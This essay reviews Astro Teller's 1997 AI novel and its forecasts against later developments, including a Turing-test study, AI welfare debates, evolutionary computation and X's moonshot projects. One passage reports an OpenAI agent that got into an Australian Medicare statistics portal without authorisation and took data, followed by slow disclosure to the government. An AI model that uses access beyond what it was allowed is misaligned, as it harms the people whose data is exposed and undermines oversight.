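The forecast of a crude early version held up well. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose on almost any subject. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, followed on 30 November 2022, a month before the forecast period ended. Both often made things up, but Teller had forecast only a crude version. His date was early even for an optimist. Ray Kurzweil, probably the best known of the optimists, bet in 2002 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

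Teller also predicted that as machines improved, the public would keep raising its standards to avoid admitting, for example, that a machine could be creative. People have often done this. But the prediction also makes his forecast rather hard to disprove, since he could attribute any disagreement to raised standards. Turing's test is a fairer check because Turing described it in 1950, well before Teller made his forecast.

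### A program that seems like Edgar

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment using what most scholars regard as the standard version of the test. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program on a split screen for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 games. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of its games, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so it seemed more human to them than the real people did. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent of its games, which shows that they could tell some programs from people.

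GPT-4.5 needed a persona to do this. The researchers had told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. Without that persona it won only 36 per cent of its games. One of the more reliable signs that a witness was human was not knowing something that any AI should know.

Edgar would do badly at passing for human, because he doesn't hide how much he has read and Alice found him too clueless to be a person. But he isn't trying to pass, and Teller never predicted that Edgar's cousin would. The experiment therefore supports the part of the forecast that required programs to hold a conversation. It also shows that they can imitate a teenager, though the forecast didn't depend on that. It can't show what a program would do with several weeks and an internet connection.

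AI agents are a closer comparison there. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using software and the web. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) calls the breach the first of its kind. OpenAI told the government only in September, and apologised for both the breach and its slow response. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

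Edgar's break-ins are more serious because he seeks out secret files. The authorities in the novel go after the program, whereas Australia is going after the developers. Nobody seems to have proposed confining the agent. Australia plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies, and a government review suggested making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

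On this evidence, the "cousin" of Edgar that Teller forecast has arrived about a year before his deadline. The main difference is that Edgar says hello to Alice without being asked, whereas today's agents generally start work because a person has given them a task. "Cousin" is loose enough to cover that difference, but Teller's stricter phrase, a program that seems *just* like Edgar, may not be.

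### Rights for machines

In his boldest forecast, Teller saw a good chance that most people alive in 1997 would live to see computers whose actions demanded moral and personal rights. About half the world's population was then in its mid-twenties or younger, so the forecast could still come true until roughly the 2040s.

He thought people would take this hard. Copernicus had moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin had shown that humans were not its purpose. Computers would now show that humans weren't even "the mental center of the universe". He rated Deep Blue's victory 4.5 on the Richter scale and warned that an 8.5 was coming, which would mean about 10,000 times as much shaking. He suggested that humans might be the last evolutionary step before "the immortal and self-improving devices", and quoted Isaac Asimov's hope that the machines would keep people as pets. The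 suggestion is surprisingly bleak, given that he calls his novel pro-science in the same interview.

Machines have no such rights so far, but people have begun to argue about whether they should. In August 2025 Anthropic let its chatbot Claude end abusive conversations, after tests in which Claude showed a "pattern of apparent distress" when asked for harmful content. The Independent's *Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot can now end conversations if it is distressed* reported that the company was "highly uncertain" about its models' moral status. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a document in which Anthropic compares its relationship with Claude to that of parents raising a child. Teller had used the same comparison for Alice.

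An essay in Lawfare says the dominant opinion is still that AIs clearly have no welfare to protect. It also objects to Anthropic's policy of letting an instance of Claude end a conversation, arguing that if Claude did matter morally, Anthropic may have given it the means to kill itself. *Exegesis* raises the same problem, but Edgar's case is easier to judge in one respect, because he has weeks of memories, knows what he is about to do and says goodbye.

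Researchers have started looking for the test of consciousness that Teller couldn't describe. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* reports an experiment in which language models tried to score points while some choices carried a stated penalty of pain or reward of pleasure. Past a certain intensity, the models gave up points in most responses to avoid the pain or get the pleasure. But a model trained on many accounts of people avoiding pain might answer the same way without feeling any, so the experiment doesn't resolve Teller's doubt. His forecast may not depend on an answer, though. He said that the machines' *actions* would demand rights, and people could grant those rights without settling what the machines feel.

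### The $1,000 bet

Teller told an interviewer that if he had to bet $1,000 on one technique for producing a real Edgar, he would choose evolutionary computation, which creates programs by repeatedly varying many candidates and keeping those that score best. He called this an educated guess, reasoning that evolution had already produced human-level intelligence once.

Suppose the task is to find a formula that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 6 and 12. The computer starts with some random formulas and, for each one, adds up how far its three results are from the correct ones.

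| Formula | Results for 1, 2 and 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x × x | 1, 4, 9 | 6 |
| x + x | 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| x + 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 11 |

The computer keeps the best two formulas and makes new ones from them. Changing one piece of x × x at random might give x × 3, which lowers the error to 4. Replacing the first x in x + x with x × x gives x × x + x, which has no error, and the computer reaches it without instructions to try that formula or any understanding of why it works.

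Teller's own research used the same method on harder problems. With Manuela Veloso, his supervisor at Carnegie Mellon, he built PADO, a system that evolved programs to recognise what was in an image or a sound recording. With this method, a bad score doesn't show which part of a program is at fault, so most changes are guesses. In a 1996 paper, Teller and Veloso pointed out that neural networks, which learn by adjusting large sets of numbers, already had a good procedure for tracing errors to their source. They proposed a similar procedure for evolving programs, and it became the core of Teller's doctoral thesis.

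Language models learn by that procedure. For the same small task, the computer could start with the formula a × x × x + b × x, with a at 1 and b at 0. The results fall short by 1, 2 and 3. The computer uses calculus to find how much a small change in each number would reduce the error, adjusts both at once, and repeats this until both settle at 1. Training a language model means doing this with billions of numbers, and the task is to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train the model further, using feedback on its answers. The method works on one candidate and calculates every adjustment, because random changes to billions of numbers would take far too long.

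So Teller would have lost his $1,000. Evolution did produce human intelligence, which shows that the method can work, but it took billions of years, so that success doesn't make it a good bet to get there first. His own laboratory later helped neural networks, the rival approach, to succeed. In *The Moonshot Mindset with Adam Savage and Sergey Brin* (2026), an episode of X's podcast, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin calls Google Brain the most important project to come out of X. Brain worked on neural networks when the field was unpopular, and is now part of Google DeepMind.

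Evolutionary computation has had a modest revival since then, though this doesn't win Teller the bet. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and the system keeps the versions that score best. The models were trained on a lot of code, so their proposals are much better than random ones.

### From novelist to Captain of Moonshots

In his 2018 oral history, *Astro Teller's Interview*, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has online, Teller recalled that universities wanted him as a professor when he finished his doctorate, and that he also thought about writing for a living. But he worked unusually well with a group of colleagues at Carnegie Mellon. He decided that he could teach or write later but might not find such a group again, and he persuaded them to leave the university and start a company with him.

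Several more ventures followed. One, BodyMedia, made armbands that estimated how much energy the wearer was using. Nawbatt's *Lessons from a Ferocious Learner* also mentions a hedge fund. Teller returned to writing with *Sacred Cows* (2014), a non-fiction book about marriage and divorce that he wrote with his wife, Danielle Teller.

X began in 2010 as Google X, partly to house Google's self-driving car project. Sebastian Thrun, who had started that project, co-founded the laboratory and brought in Teller as second in command. Thrun left after about two years to run Udacity, an online education company, and Teller took over. When Teller asked Brin what his title should be, Brin said only that it mustn't make him sound like a banker, and Teller chose "Captain of Moonshots".

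X defines a moonshot as a huge problem, a radical solution and a breakthrough technology that might make it possible. Teller told the museum's interviewer that "moonshot" was better marketing, but that the Manhattan Project was in some ways a better comparison than the Moon landings, because it gathered talented people in one place for a short time to attempt something that might not be possible. On the 2026 podcast he traced his interest in places like that to the stories he heard about Los Alamos when he was six or seven, without mentioning *Exegesis*.

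Teller does, however, reason about X's projects much as he did about AI in 1997. That year he told Penguin Random House that some goals are hard because they would break a law of physics, and others because nobody knows how to begin. He put AI in the second group, and his reply to people who called it impossible was that "a failure of the imagination does not constitute a proof". In 2018 he made the same case for self-driving cars. He said that people can drive, so driving is possible, and he saw no reason why a computer couldn't learn to do it.

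### Cars, balloons and 2,000 dead ideas

X abandons most of the ideas it tries. Teller said in 2026 that the laboratory had started and killed about 2,000 ideas in 16 years, and that 99 per cent of what it tries is not a once-in-a-generation opportunity. StrictlyVC Download (2025), a TechCrunch podcast, puts the share of ideas that X deliberately kills early at 98 per cent.

Teller advises starting with the part of a project most likely to fail. His example is a project to get a monkey to recite Shakespeare on top of a ten-foot pedestal. He would start with the monkey, because it may never learn, while anyone can build a pedestal. Building the pedestal first is tempting because the job then looks half done. People at X now say "this is the monkey" to mean the riskiest part of a problem. Teller also tells new staff that they belong to X and not to any one project, since people who belong to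 a project will try to keep it alive.

Fortune (2014) listed X's projects as self-driving cars, the computerised glasses called Glass, internet balloons, flying wind turbines and nanoparticles for detecting cancer. The cars have been the most successful. The Ford minivan that Teller described in 1997 could steer itself but not brake, whereas Waymo, the company that grew out of X's car project, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

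The balloon project, Loon, was meant to provide internet access from the stratosphere. When the team lost a balloon early on, they tracked it across the United States into northern Canada through UFO reports. By 2018 quite a few balloons were in the air, and Astro Teller had discovered that Edward Teller had argued for communications balloons in the late 1970s. The engineers were working on how long the balloons could stay up and how to pass a signal from one to the next. Loon became a separate company that year, and Alphabet closed it in 2021 because it couldn't get the costs low enough.

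Cost was, at least in the end, Loon's "monkey", X's term for the hardest part of a project, which its rule is to tackle first. Teller admits that for the first two or three years nobody at X talked about "techno-economics", meaning whether a technology could ever earn enough to cover its costs. Now he wants that question in the first conversation. Part of Loon survives in Taara, which connects places on the ground using the beams of light that Loon's engineers developed to carry data between balloons. Teller (2026) explains in *Bringing Moonshots to Market* that Taara is now an independent company, one of several that X has spun out with money from a venture fund set up to back its projects.

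Teller signed that post, dated 3 August 2026, as Captain of Moonshots, so he was still in charge then. Spider's Web's *Wizjoner czy ściemniacz na usługach Big Techu* ("Visionary or bluffer in the service of Big Tech", 2026), a Polish profile of Teller, suggests that X's unofficial purpose is probably publicity. That may be partly true, but projects like Waymo and Google Brain would be a needlessly expensive way to get publicity.

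In late 2025 Teller told TechCrunch that people should stop treating AI like magic and start treating it like electricity. Electricity has no rights, so the comparison is very different from the idea of a machine with moral and personal rights. But he was talking about hype, and may not have changed his mind about the longer run.

### What an inventor owes the public

In 1997 Teller reluctantly drew the moral from *Exegesis* that a scientist, like a parent, should give her creation what structure she can. In 2018 he described a different duty, which he said he had inherited from Edward Teller. He said inventors bear a great responsibility, but should leave public policy to politicians and generals after teaching them enough about a technology to make good decisions. In his view, governing well is as hard as doing science well, and something has gone badly wrong if scientists are better at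 governing than the people in office. He added that the administration at the time made this hard to believe.

The two views are reasonably compatible, since the first is about how a maker treats the machine and the second is about who decides what society does with it. Alice fails by both standards. She keeps Edgar secret, so no official can learn about him from her before the break-ins start. Teller also shares some of his grandfather's dislike of secrecy, and thinks secrecy can be very destructive when people misuse it. But the novel portrays the officials critically too, since the NSA's decisions after it learns about Edgar are hardly better than Alice's.

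The division of labour is also less clear-cut than Teller makes it sound, because an inventor who decides what to build and when to release it has already made some of the policy. Edward Teller was a poor model of restraint. By his grandson's account, he spent much of his life among politicians and military men because he thought the world needed him to save it, and he was unhappy there.

It is easy to neglect even the less demanding half of the duty, which is to keep officials informed. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about its agent, and the government now wants to require rapid notification by law.
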